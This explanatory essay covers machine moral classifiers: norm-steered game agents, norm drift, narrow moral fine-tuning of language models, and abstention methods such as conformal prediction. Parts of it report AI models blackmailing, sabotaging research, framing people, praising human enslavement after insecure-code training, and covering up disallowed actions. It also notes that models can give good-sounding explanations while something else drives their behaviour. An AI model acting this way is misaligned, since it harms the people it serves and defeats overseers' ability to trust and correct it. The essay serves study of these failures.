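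In the superhero game, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter than the peaceful one. All four agents again earned the maximum reward, but the task-only agent favoured the violent route. The approval and net approval agents almost always took the peaceful route, and the policy-shaping agent took it more than half the time.

In the post office game, a clerk earns rewards for stamping forms, and each time the clerk helps somebody, one form becomes worthless. The approval and net approval agents almost never helped. The policy-shaping agent took two to six times as many helpful actions as the others, but it earned only about 40% of the best task score. Some of that loss came late in training, when the agent was not becoming any more helpful, so helping people does not explain all of it.

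The formulas help explain these results. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by any level of approval is still zero, so an agent that only has its reward multiplied gains nothing from helping. By the same reasoning, the approval agent should have ignored its teammates in the playground, but it didn't. Policy shaping avoids the problem with zero, but its formula has another flaw if preference scores can be negative. An act with a preference of −2 and a net approval of −1 scores +2, so the classifier's disapproval makes the act more attractive.

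### What the classifier approved of

Al Nahian and colleagues also published the classifier's average scores for each command, after normalising them. Some are alarming.

| Command | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
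| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated annoying teammates almost as favorably as helping them. It rated shooting the robbers slightly better than persuading them to surrender, and walking south worse than beating an informant. The same classifier judged about 90% of unseen sentences from the comic correctly. The playground game was meant to be close to the comic, so unfamiliar subject matter does little to explain these ratings. The comic's shortage of neutral acts may explain the low rating for walking south.

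These scores make the playground result hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, every command outside the shortest route to finishing the task counts as normative unless it makes the agent fail. That would include commands that annoy teammates, so the 40% may contain a lot of bad behaviour. The superhero result is better evidence because the researchers compared peaceful acts directly with violent ones.

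Even in the superhero game, the agent's conduct depended on how its actions were described. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the net approval agent with one fixed set of descriptions at a time. With two of the three sets, it strongly preferred peaceful acts. With the third, the classifier gave some descriptions the opposite of the intended label, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent acts. The agents could not choose how to describe their actions, but a robot that used a language model to describe its own plans could search through wordings as well as actions.

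### Steering agents in the MACHIAVELLI games

A larger experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games with labels for whether each choice involves deception, killing, stealing and so on. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for each kind of wrongdoing on one group of these games and used the classifiers in ten others. They also trained a separate agent on each of the ten test games, purely to win points, so only the classifiers had to transfer to new stories.

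The classifiers came in only when the trained agents played. In each scene, the agent's preferences give every available action a probability, P_agent, and the classifier's scores give it another, P_classifier, which is higher for actions that seem less likely to be wrong. The steered agent chooses with probability

(1 − α) × P_agent + α × P_classifier

If α is 0, the agent plays for points as before, and if α is 1, the classifier alone chooses the action. Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 90%, and the classifier gives that action a probability of 5%. With α at 0.5, the steered agent kills the guard 47.5% of the time. At this setting, the classifier can at most halve the probability of a bad action, however confident it is.

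On average, the classifiers flagged 90% of the choices that had the target attribute, but most of the choices they flagged did not have it. The precision figures below are calculated as F1 × R / (2R − F1), where R is the published recall and F1 is a published score that combines precision and recall. The other columns show violations as a percentage of the number in random play. "True labels" refers to an agent that used the correct labels instead of a classifier's guesses.

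| Attribute | Recall | Precision | Points only | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 85% | 29% | 142 | 79 | 65 | 34 |
| Killing | 94% | 11% | 162 | 101 | 50 | 30 |
| Stealing | 98% | 6% | 134 | 93 | 71 | 43 |
| Unfair treatment | 67% | 1% | 172 | 100 | 90 | 23 |

The killing classifier is an example of the rare-violation problem. Its scores imply that about 1% of choices involved killing and that it wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the others, which would make eight or nine of every ten alarms false.

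Steering still worked fairly well for killing because the method compares the actions within a scene. If the classifier gives every choice in a battle a high score, the agent can take the lowest-scoring one. A false alarm then does no moral harm, though the agent may lose points. But this only works if the classifier ranks the actions correctly, and the classifier for unfair treatment was too weak. It reduced violations to 90, while correct labels would have reduced them to 23.

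Violations of all kinds fell from 162 to 100 with α at 0.5 and to 95 with α at 1. These totals are averages over agents that each avoided one attribute. The steered agents also scored lower, winning 15.6% of the available points with α at 0.5 and 11.9% with α at 1, compared with 29.7% for the original agents. With α at 1, points have no effect on an agent's choices, and the agents did no better than random play, which won 12.0%. Better classifiers would not have solved this, because even the agent with the true labels won only 13.1%.

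Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their steering method gives better alignment than building the classifiers into training, but their own comparison looks less favourable to me. Agents trained with an "artificial conscience", a penalty for actions that a classifier labelled harmful, had 106 violations and won 27.7% of the points. Their reduction in total violations was about nine tenths of that achieved by agents steered at α = 0.5, and they lost only 2 percentage points of reward instead of 14. Steering is better if the aim is to suppress one kind of wrong, such as killing, or if retraining the agent is impractical. It can also be applied in reverse, which could undo much of the artificial conscience's effect.

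Suppressing one wrong can encourage another. Across the steered agents, killing and physical harm tended to fall when deception and spying rose, probably because the games often offer lying as the alternative to fighting. The differences for stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant, since there were only ten games and the original agents' behaviour varied greatly from game to game.

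Neither this experiment nor the one with the comic-trained classifier tested a classifier against an agent that searches hard for its errors. The MACHIAVELLI agents had finished training before they were combined with the classifiers, so they could not have learned to exploit the classifiers' errors. Al Nahian and colleagues' agents did train with the classifier for thousands of games, but they could choose only from a short list of commands. An agent that can write its own plans can try far more than 50 actions.

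### When the norms or the people change

A classifier can get worse as the community around it changes, even if no agent is searching for its errors. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied this using 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them, for reasons such as racist or sexist content.

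The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equally large sample from the whole period. They tested both on comments from the last eight months that neither had seen. The classifier with some recent training data had an F1 of 0.632, and the one with only older data had 0.590. The gap widened from 0.693 versus 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.572 versus 0.473 in June 2020.

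The pandemic was probably the main cause of the decline. The word "corona" appeared about 3,000 times in the comments of March and April 2020, and a classifier trained on the earlier comments had learned nothing about it. This would be a covariate shift. If the moderators also changed their standards during those months, there was a concept shift too, and the two effects cannot be separated with this data. Outdated training does not explain the whole decline, because the other classifier got worse too. Only a third of its training comments came from the test period, and the later comments may have been harder to judge.

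Written rules give some idea of how often norms change. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) tracked the rules of 2,281 Reddit communities from 2011 to 2023. For each type of rule, they divided the number of changes between snapshots by the number of rules observed. Rules against harassment and off-topic posts were the most stable, at about 0.70, and rules about enforcement were the least stable, at 1.08. A classifier for basic civility might therefore stay current longer than one for procedures. But the measure counts how many rules of each type a community has, so it misses changes in how moderators apply a rule whose wording stays the same.

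A community can keep its classifier up to date by labelling new cases. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2022), in *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection*, tried this with 32,439 edits to Wikipedia articles, about 7% of them vandalism. To simulate a change of norms, they relabelled a group of 618 similar acts of vandalism as acceptable, which was about half of the vandalism in the later data. One version of their system then learned from batches of 512 edits, and another from each edit as it arrived.

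| | Learning in batches | Learning edit by edit |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism caught, norms unchanged | 91% | 86% |
| Vandalism caught, norms changed | 87% | 78% |
| Newly acceptable edits passed | 87% | 93% |

Without updates, a classifier that caught 91% of the old vandalism would presumably have kept flagging about 91% of the edits that the community now accepted. Both versions learned the new norm, but the one that learned edit by edit became too lenient in general and missed more of what was still forbidden. The simulation was also easier than real life, because the relabelled edits resembled one another and the feedback was perfectly consistent. Members of a real community would disagree about the new norm for some time.

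Enforcement can change how people behave. A team in the Wikidata contest noticed that vandalism had dropped sharply around April 2015, mostly because malicious edits to labels and descriptions had become much rarer. Their paper, *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017), suggests that Wikidata had acted against such edits. The team discarded all data from before May 2015 because the old signs of vandalism no longer applied.

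Something similar could happen in the care home. Residents who dislike having their refusals reported might take the tablet from the robot and hide it in a pocket instead of refusing it. The number of refusals would fall, and the robot's records would wrongly show that these residents were taking their medicine.

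## What narrow moral training does to large language models

MedEthEx had only four cases and a preference for short clauses from which to derive its rule. Developers have already trained a large language model on enormous amounts of text in which people condemn, excuse and argue about nearly every kind of conduct. Suppose the care home's designers fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on their 100 labelled refusals. This training may only need to select one of the model's existing dispositions, rather than build a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable conduct from nothing, so a small training set could have large effects, good or bad, far outside its own domain.

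### Selecting a disposition

A simplified calculation shows how selection differs from building. Suppose a model could behave like any of three assistants: an unrestricted one that helps with everything, a cautious one that refuses every kind of harmful request, and a patchy one that refuses only requests to harass somebody. Before fine-tuning, the probability is 98.99% that the model behaves like the unrestricted assistant, 1% that it behaves like the cautious one, and 0.01% that it behaves like the patchy one.

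The designers now train it on five requests for help with harassment, each followed by a refusal. If the unrestricted assistant would refuse such a request 10% of the time and the other two would refuse 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule each example multiplies the odds of "cautious" against "unrestricted" by nine. Five examples multiply the odds by 9^5, or 59,049, raising them from about 1:99 to about 600:1.

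The odds of "cautious" against "patchy" stay at 100 to 1 no matter how many harassment examples are added, because both assistants refuse harassment equally often. The fine-tuned model's response to a request for a bomb recipe therefore depends on its earlier training. The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights instead of applying Bayes' rule, but the experiments below fit this picture fairly well.

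Most of these experiments measure a model's conduct, such as whether it helps with a harmful request, rather than its accuracy as a classifier. A model can correctly label an act as wrong and still do it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reproduces the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail in a fictional test. The model wrote that using an employee's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and then put its assigned goal first.

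Results about conduct still have some bearing on classifiers. If narrow training changes what a model does in unrelated domains, it has changed something those domains share, so a classifier made by fine-tuning the same model might also give different verdicts there, whether right or wrong. A probe carries less of this risk because training it leaves the language model unchanged.

### Emergent misalignment

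The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably the better guide to the size of the effect.

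The controls help explain this change. A model trained on secure code did not show it. Another model was trained on the same flawed code, but in its training examples the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. The model's later conduct depended on whether the training examples showed an assistant betraying a trusting user by slipping flaws into their program, or helping a user who had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose.

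Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most of these requests, so its training had not simply removed the safeguards. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, their 2026 article in *Nature*, reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

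One explanation is the persona selection model, which holds that a language model learns to simulate many kinds of character during its first training, and that later training elicits and refines one of them. Anthropic argues that human-like behaviour is largely a default that developers don't have to instil. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users' programs is more likely to be a malicious character than an honest one, so training on such answers favours a character who also gives malicious advice about other things. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found supporting evidence in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025). They identified patterns in a model's activations that strongly affected the misbehaviour, including one they linked to toxic characters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good conduct.

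The damage is also uneven, with some questions drawing many more bad answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test questions alone, before the narrow training, and used them to predict some of the variation in how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. This suggests that the bad behaviour comes partly from something already in the model before fine-tuning.

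Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule for one narrow training set, looking for a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and did not find one. The patchy assistant in the calculation above would be such a version, and its low starting probability would explain why it is hard to reach. But their search was limited, so another training method might still reach it.

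### Grue and green

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They take the idea of projectability from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who explained it with an invented colour word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. For emeralds first examined on or after that date, the first hypothesis predicts green, as everybody expects, and the second predicts blue. In Goodman's terms, "green" is projectable, meaning that observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones, and "grue"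 is not.

Evidence and logic alone do not settle whether to project the hypothesis that uses "green" or the one that uses "grue". Goodman showed that "grue" needs a date in its definition, which makes it look artificial, only if one starts from "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the same word with the colours swapped, would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it, and words that pick out the same things, in a great many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue".

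MedEthEx's rival rules were a moral version of Goodman's problem, since they fitted the same four cases but disagreed about a fifth. Similarly, if a language model is trained on refusals of harassment, the examples fit both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harassment". Del Pinal and colleagues suggest, in effect, that the first round of training serves as entrenchment. A moral outlook should extend predictably to new cases if it has a robust and coherent place in that training. Otherwise, it might fit the training examples just as well but go wrong elsewhere, even if it is a good theory. They use "projectability" more loosely than Goodman did, to mean how far a trained model keeps behaving as expected as the test cases become less like its training cases.

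### Five hundred examples from one category

The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small model with seven billion weights, which they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It gave harmful answers to about 92% of 240 requests from HarmBench.

The researchers then wrote four constitutions of ten principles each. The consequentialist one bases judgements of conduct on outcomes, and the deontological one bases them on duties that hold whatever the outcome. Under the virtue constitution, the assistant should cultivate honesty, justice and sound judgement. Under the subordinate one, which is based on Aristotle's account of natural slavery, it should serve ends that humans set. A much larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's answers according to each constitution. For example, if a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the rewritten answer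 was a refusal under all four constitutions, but the reasons differed.

Every trained model received 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 of these rewritten safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the broad models, but only harassment or only illegal acts for each narrow model. Two other language models screened the candidates for the narrow sets to keep one other category entirely out of each. They found two harassment requests out of 700 that touched on chemical or biological harm, which the researchers removed, and no illegal-acts requests that involved misinformation.

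| Safety examples | Tested on | Virtue | Subordinate | Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many categories | All requests | 4.4% | 15.8% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Illegal acts only | All requests | 9.5% | 19.4% | 13.3% | 10.2% |
| Harassment only | All requests | 22.0% | 35.8% | 18.5% | 22.8% |
| Illegal acts only | Misinformation | 13.3% | 28.9% | 24.4% | 15.2% |
| Harassment only | Chemical and biological | 44.3% | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.7% |

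*Share of answers that were harmful. The model they started from scored 92.1% on all requests, 90.7% on misinformation and 97.6% on chemical and biological harm.*

Even the weakest narrow model, the subordinate one trained on harassment, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than its source. An effect that large is very unlikely to be an accident, but it was weaker for requests further from the training topic. Averaged over the four constitutions, the models trained on harassment gave harmful answers to 6% of harassment requests, 25% of all requests and 39% of requests about chemical and biological harm.

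The models trained on illegal acts did better, but their training was hardly narrow, since hacking and making weapons are usually illegal. On chemical and biological requests, an average of 9% of their answers were harmful, about the same as the 10% for the broadly trained models. Harassment requests are a better test of the effect of narrow training.

Because HarmBench contains only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. The 500 helpful examples presumably limited needless refusals, but Del Pinal and colleagues do not report how often the trained models refused harmless requests. Their results therefore show that caution spreads from one category to others, but not whether the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones spreads too.

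### Which constitution projects best

Del Pinal and colleagues found that the virtue constitution did best after broad training, but the consequentialist one did best after training on harassment alone, with 18.5% harmful answers compared with 22.0% for virtue. They conclude that designers who choose a constitution by its score on familiar cases may not get the one that works best on unfamiliar cases.

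The principle is plausible, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. Each model answered each request five times, and the significance test treated the results as 1,200 independent trials, which makes the 3.5-point gap about 2.1 standard errors. But a model's five answers to the same request are likely to be similar, and if they were identical, the gap would be only about one standard error. Comparing the models request by request would be more precise than either calculation. There also seems to have been only one training run for each condition, and a second might change the order.

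The reversal on misinformation is larger. After broad training, the consequentialist, virtue and deontological models each gave harmful answers to 3–5% of these requests. After training on illegal acts only, the consequentialist model did so for 24.4%, a much higher rate than the other two. But this comparison includes only 54 requests.

Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether all four constitutions had activated the same generally decent assistant. They asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism), deontology, virtue ethics or deference to authority. The deontological model trained on harassment agreed with 96% of the deontological statements, up from 63% for its source model, and with 35% of the utilitarian ones, down from 61%. The consequentialist model moved in the opposite direction, agreeing with 32% of the deontological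 statements and 84% of the utilitarian ones. Both were trained on refusals of the same harassment requests, so a generally decent assistant cannot explain the difference.

A measure called constitutional voice summarises such shifts. It is the change in agreement with a model's own theory minus the average change for the other three. For the deontological model trained on harassment, agreement rose by 33 points on its own theory and fell by 26, 4 and 3.3 points on the others. The average fall was 11.1 points, so the model's constitutional voice is 33 + 11.1, or about 44 points.

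The results for the other two constitutions give weaker support. The source model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements, which left little room for agreement to increase. The broadly trained subordinate model gave hedged answers so often that its score is hard to interpret.

The large shifts could also come from the models picking up vocabulary. The training answers are written in the language of their moral theory. The deontological refusal about the co-worker, for instance, mentions "categorical moral prohibitions" and the wrong of using others merely as means. A model that had learned this vocabulary would naturally endorse statements written in the same terms. The test measures which statements a model would say, so it is good evidence that a way of talking carried over. It would take a different test to show whether the models would also choose differently in a dilemma where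 the theories conflict.

### Training close to the test and far from it

Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets that differed in how closely they resembled the behaviour they wanted to change. In their tests, an AI agent pursuing an assigned goal had an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took such opportunities in 22% of runs on average before the researchers gave it several kinds of further training.

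| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations nearly the same as the test had surprisingly little effect. Training on answers that explained why the bad option was wrong worked much better. Examples in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only helps them think it through worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like the test.

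Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour, which is more relevant to new cases. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this assessment, while the model trained on advice did best of those they compared. They describe a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on cases like those in a test can therefore improve the test result while leaving most of the problem in place. The care home's designers would risk the same if they trained their classifier on notes modelled closely on their 30 test pairs.

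Another method changed the model's starting dispositions instead of its answers. Before the usual conversational training, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. In the earlier calculation, the documents raise the starting probability of a well-behaved assistant, so a better disposition is available for later training to select. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

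Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from demonstrations, but their comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons. The most important step in making the advice examples was a final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution. Without it, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewrite could have changed an answer's tone, thoroughness and recommendation as well as its reasoning. The researchers admit that they can't fully explain several of their findings. They also worked mainly with older Claude models and Anthropic's own tests, and they warn that a score of zero on those tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere.

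### Why Anthropic's accounts differ

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is compatible with the May results. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carried over better than others on particular tests. Lindsey gives a general judgement, after a period in which Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The update explains a team's priorities rather than reporting an experiment, so it gives no rate to compare with the earlier ones. Still, its writers have unusually good access to the models and little obvious reason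 to understate their company's success.

Lindsey also notes that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Good explanations are therefore weaker evidence of good dispositions. The explanations in the advice examples were the kind a user sees, and a model could learn to produce them while something else determines its behavior.

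Training against tests does not always give narrow results, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For each failure, the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, so a trick that fit only one was less likely to succeed. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that more varied training environments helped. But the transfer that Chen and colleagues report is mostly between different tests of the same failure, which is less broad than transfer from writing insecure code to saying that humanity should be enslaved.

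If the care home's designers fine-tune a language model, they could borrow from both sets of experiments by having nurses add a reason to each label and by collecting notes, written in many styles, about residents refusing many different medicines. They could also write cases about falls, visitors and privacy, leave them out of the training set, and compare the model's verdicts on them before and after fine-tuning. If those verdicts changed, training on labels about tablets would have altered how the model judges other parts of residents' lives, and the nurses could check whether the new verdicts were better.

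## Recognising cases the classifier should not judge

100 labelled refusals cannot prepare the care home's classifier for everything residents will do, no matter how its designers train it. They can let it abstain, which means passing a case to a nurse without giving a verdict. Abstaining differs from reporting because a report alerts the doctor, while the nurse may accept the refusal.

### Unfamiliar, borderline and disputed cases

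Mr Aziz refuses a tablet at noon because he is fasting until sunset. The training set has no refusals like this, so the case is unfamiliar, although a nurse would have little trouble judging it.

Mrs Byrne has just missed her third dose in a row, and the home's policy is to report the third. Her case is borderline, since one fewer missed dose would change the verdict. A classifier trained on few refusals with two or three missed doses may put the boundary slightly off, but nurses who know the policy would all give the same answer.

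Mrs Cole, who is lucid, refuses her heart medicine and says she has lived long enough. Half the nurses would accept her refusal and half would report it. Her case is disputed, and more labels would only measure the split more precisely.

A classifier could give all three refusals a 55% probability of needing a report. It could also be very confident about all three. It might be confident about Mr Aziz's refusal, for instance, because he gave a reason, and refusals with reasons were nearly always acceptable in the training set. The score doesn't show which problem a case has, and each problem needs a different remedy. The designers should add cases like Mr Aziz's to the training set, and somebody should check Mrs Byrne's count of missed doses. Someone with the authority to decide Mrs Cole's case should do so, because asking whichever nurse is on duty would leave the outcome to chance.

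Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to how much people disagree. The study tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of people who found it toxic. The model's lack of confidence identified the quarter of comments that divided people most with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model was 96% sure that one sarcastic comment was toxic, though only 30% of people agreed.

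Yadav also had the model answer six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measured how uncertain those answers were. This signal reached 0.75 but fell to 0.52 on a second dataset, about hate speech. It seems to work only when the narrower questions match what people disagree about.

### A third answer

Designers can instead train the classifier to choose "unclear" as one of its answers. Roger and colleagues tried this in 2023 with their question-and-answer pairs about pictures. Their three-way classifier (ethical, unethical or unclear) got 55% of test items right and rarely chose "unclear". It had few "unclear" examples to learn from, because the researchers had set aside the items that most early voters found unclear. Only 34 of the remaining 789 items had that label. About 41% of the items had just one vote, so an "unclear" label could reflect a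 single person's judgement.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) made a larger attempt. They fine-tuned four language models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The people could also choose to flip a coin. Before training, the models never chose the coin. Training raised their accuracy on new decisions by the same people from 41–46% to 56–66%, but they still missed more than 75% of the people's coin flips. In over 60% of the cases where the models chose the coin, the person had picked a patient.

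Some of these misses were unavoidable because the models predicted one person's decision without knowing whose it was. If three people in ten would flip a coin over a pair, "flip" is the wrong prediction seven times out of ten. For disputed cases, it is better to predict the share of people who would give each answer, as Lourie and colleagues did for Scruples.

### A threshold on confidence

The simplest method is to refer every case where the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The table uses invented figures for 200 refusals. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers itself.

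| Minimum confidence | Answered | Coverage | Errors | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100% | 20 | 10.0% |
| 70% | 170 | 85% | 10 | 5.9% |
| 85% | 140 | 70% | 4 | 2.9% |
| 95% | 100 | 50% | 1 | 1.0% |

The first 30 referrals remove ten errors. Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% refers 40 more cases but removes only three more errors. If nurses get 5% of such cases wrong, they would make about two errors on those 40, so the net reduction would be about one error. Referring the last 100 cases as well would increase the total number of errors, because the classifier is more accurate on them than the nurses are.

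Real trade-offs can be less favourable. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether a guardrail, a program that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs, has made the right decision. With one widely used guardrail, about 36% of decisions could pass without review if the operator tolerated errors in 10% of them. People or another system would have to check the rest.

A threshold also needs scores that vary and that match the classifier's accuracy. The usual test of that match is expected calibration error, which groups cases by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a guardrail that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after a simple rescaling. A guardrail that reasoned before answering put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so a threshold could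 single out very few cases as uncertain.

Good calibration on one kind of input may not carry over to another. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested six public guardrails on three kinds of input, and each guardrail had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one kind. PolicyGuard-4B had an error of 8 points on one collection of policy questions and 45 points on records of AI agents' actions.

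Researchers trained a small guardrail model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, with a penalty for misplaced confidence. Its average calibration error was about 8 points, compared with 43 for the model it started from. When it could defer doubtful cases, it answered 73–78% of cases, while a version trained without the penalty answered 34–42%. The version without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it did answer, so the penalised model answered more partly by accepting harder cases.

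Models can also abstain for superficial reasons. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes bias tests in which Gemma-2-9B abstained on 99.2% of one set of yes-or-no questions when the text stated a person's identity directly. When the model had to work out the identity from a puzzle, it abstained on at most 3.4%. The wording evidently triggered the abstention, much as the word "confused" triggered Program B's reports.

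### Distance from the training cases

Designers can detect unfamiliar cases by measuring how far a new case lies from the training cases, for example with the Mahalanobis distance that Guarini used. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general method, which is to compute a score s for the input and treat it as outside the training distribution if s reaches a threshold λ.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores are unreliable because classifiers learn features that separate their training classes. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way.

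Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity. Networks are often unsure about photographs that resemble their training data but show several objects, and confidence separated these from unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a test with text, a classifier was 96% accurate on material like its training data. Confidence-based methods set to accept 95% of that material also accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other collections.

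Adding an "anything else" category helps only with cases that resemble its examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra category but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. If the care home used falls and visitors as its extra examples, the classifier might still treat Mr Aziz's fast as an ordinary refusal. Although a large distance is a good reason to call a nurse, a small one is weak evidence that the training examples cover the case.

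### Disagreement among classifiers that fit the data

MedEthEx's four training cases and the commonsense inference left three possible sets of verdicts, which differ only on two refusal cases. MedEthEx kept one rule and answered both cases, but a program that kept all three sets could abstain on those two and answer the rest.

With larger models, designers can train several classifiers from different starting points, or ask one model the same question repeatedly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used repeated questions to measure how much four models' verdicts varied, then changed the scenarios. The verdict changed in about 15–25% of cases where a model had given the same verdict nearly every time, and in 35–55% where its verdicts had been fairly divided. Divided verdicts are therefore a useful warning, but a substantial risk remains even when a model's verdicts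 all agree.

Agreement is also poor evidence when the classifiers misjudge the same cases. Li and colleagues point out that models become more alike as the familiar data they fit accumulate. The models may then agree about an unfamiliar case as closely as about a familiar one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a way to set the threshold with a guarantee. The designers set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set. They give each a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the classifier's output fits the right verdict. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that verdict. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off q, where

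k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the error rate they will tolerate. For a new case, the classifier returns every verdict whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and α at 0.1, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.6, so a verdict is included only if its probability is at least 40%. A refusal with an 85% probability of needing a report gets only "report". If the two verdicts have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the refusal gets both, and the robot passes it to a nurse.

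The set of verdicts will contain the right one at least 90% of the time if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds however good or bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier returns both verdicts more often.

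But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so the robot's single verdicts can be wrong more often than it suggests. If 60% of cases get a single verdict and the other 40% get both, all the errors fall on the 60%, because an answer that includes both verdicts always includes the right one. Up to one in six of the single verdicts could then be wrong. Errors can also be concentrated in one group of cases, such as refusals that need reporting. The designers could calibrate separately on that group, but with only five such refusals in the calibration set, the strongest possible guarantee is 5/6, or about 83%.

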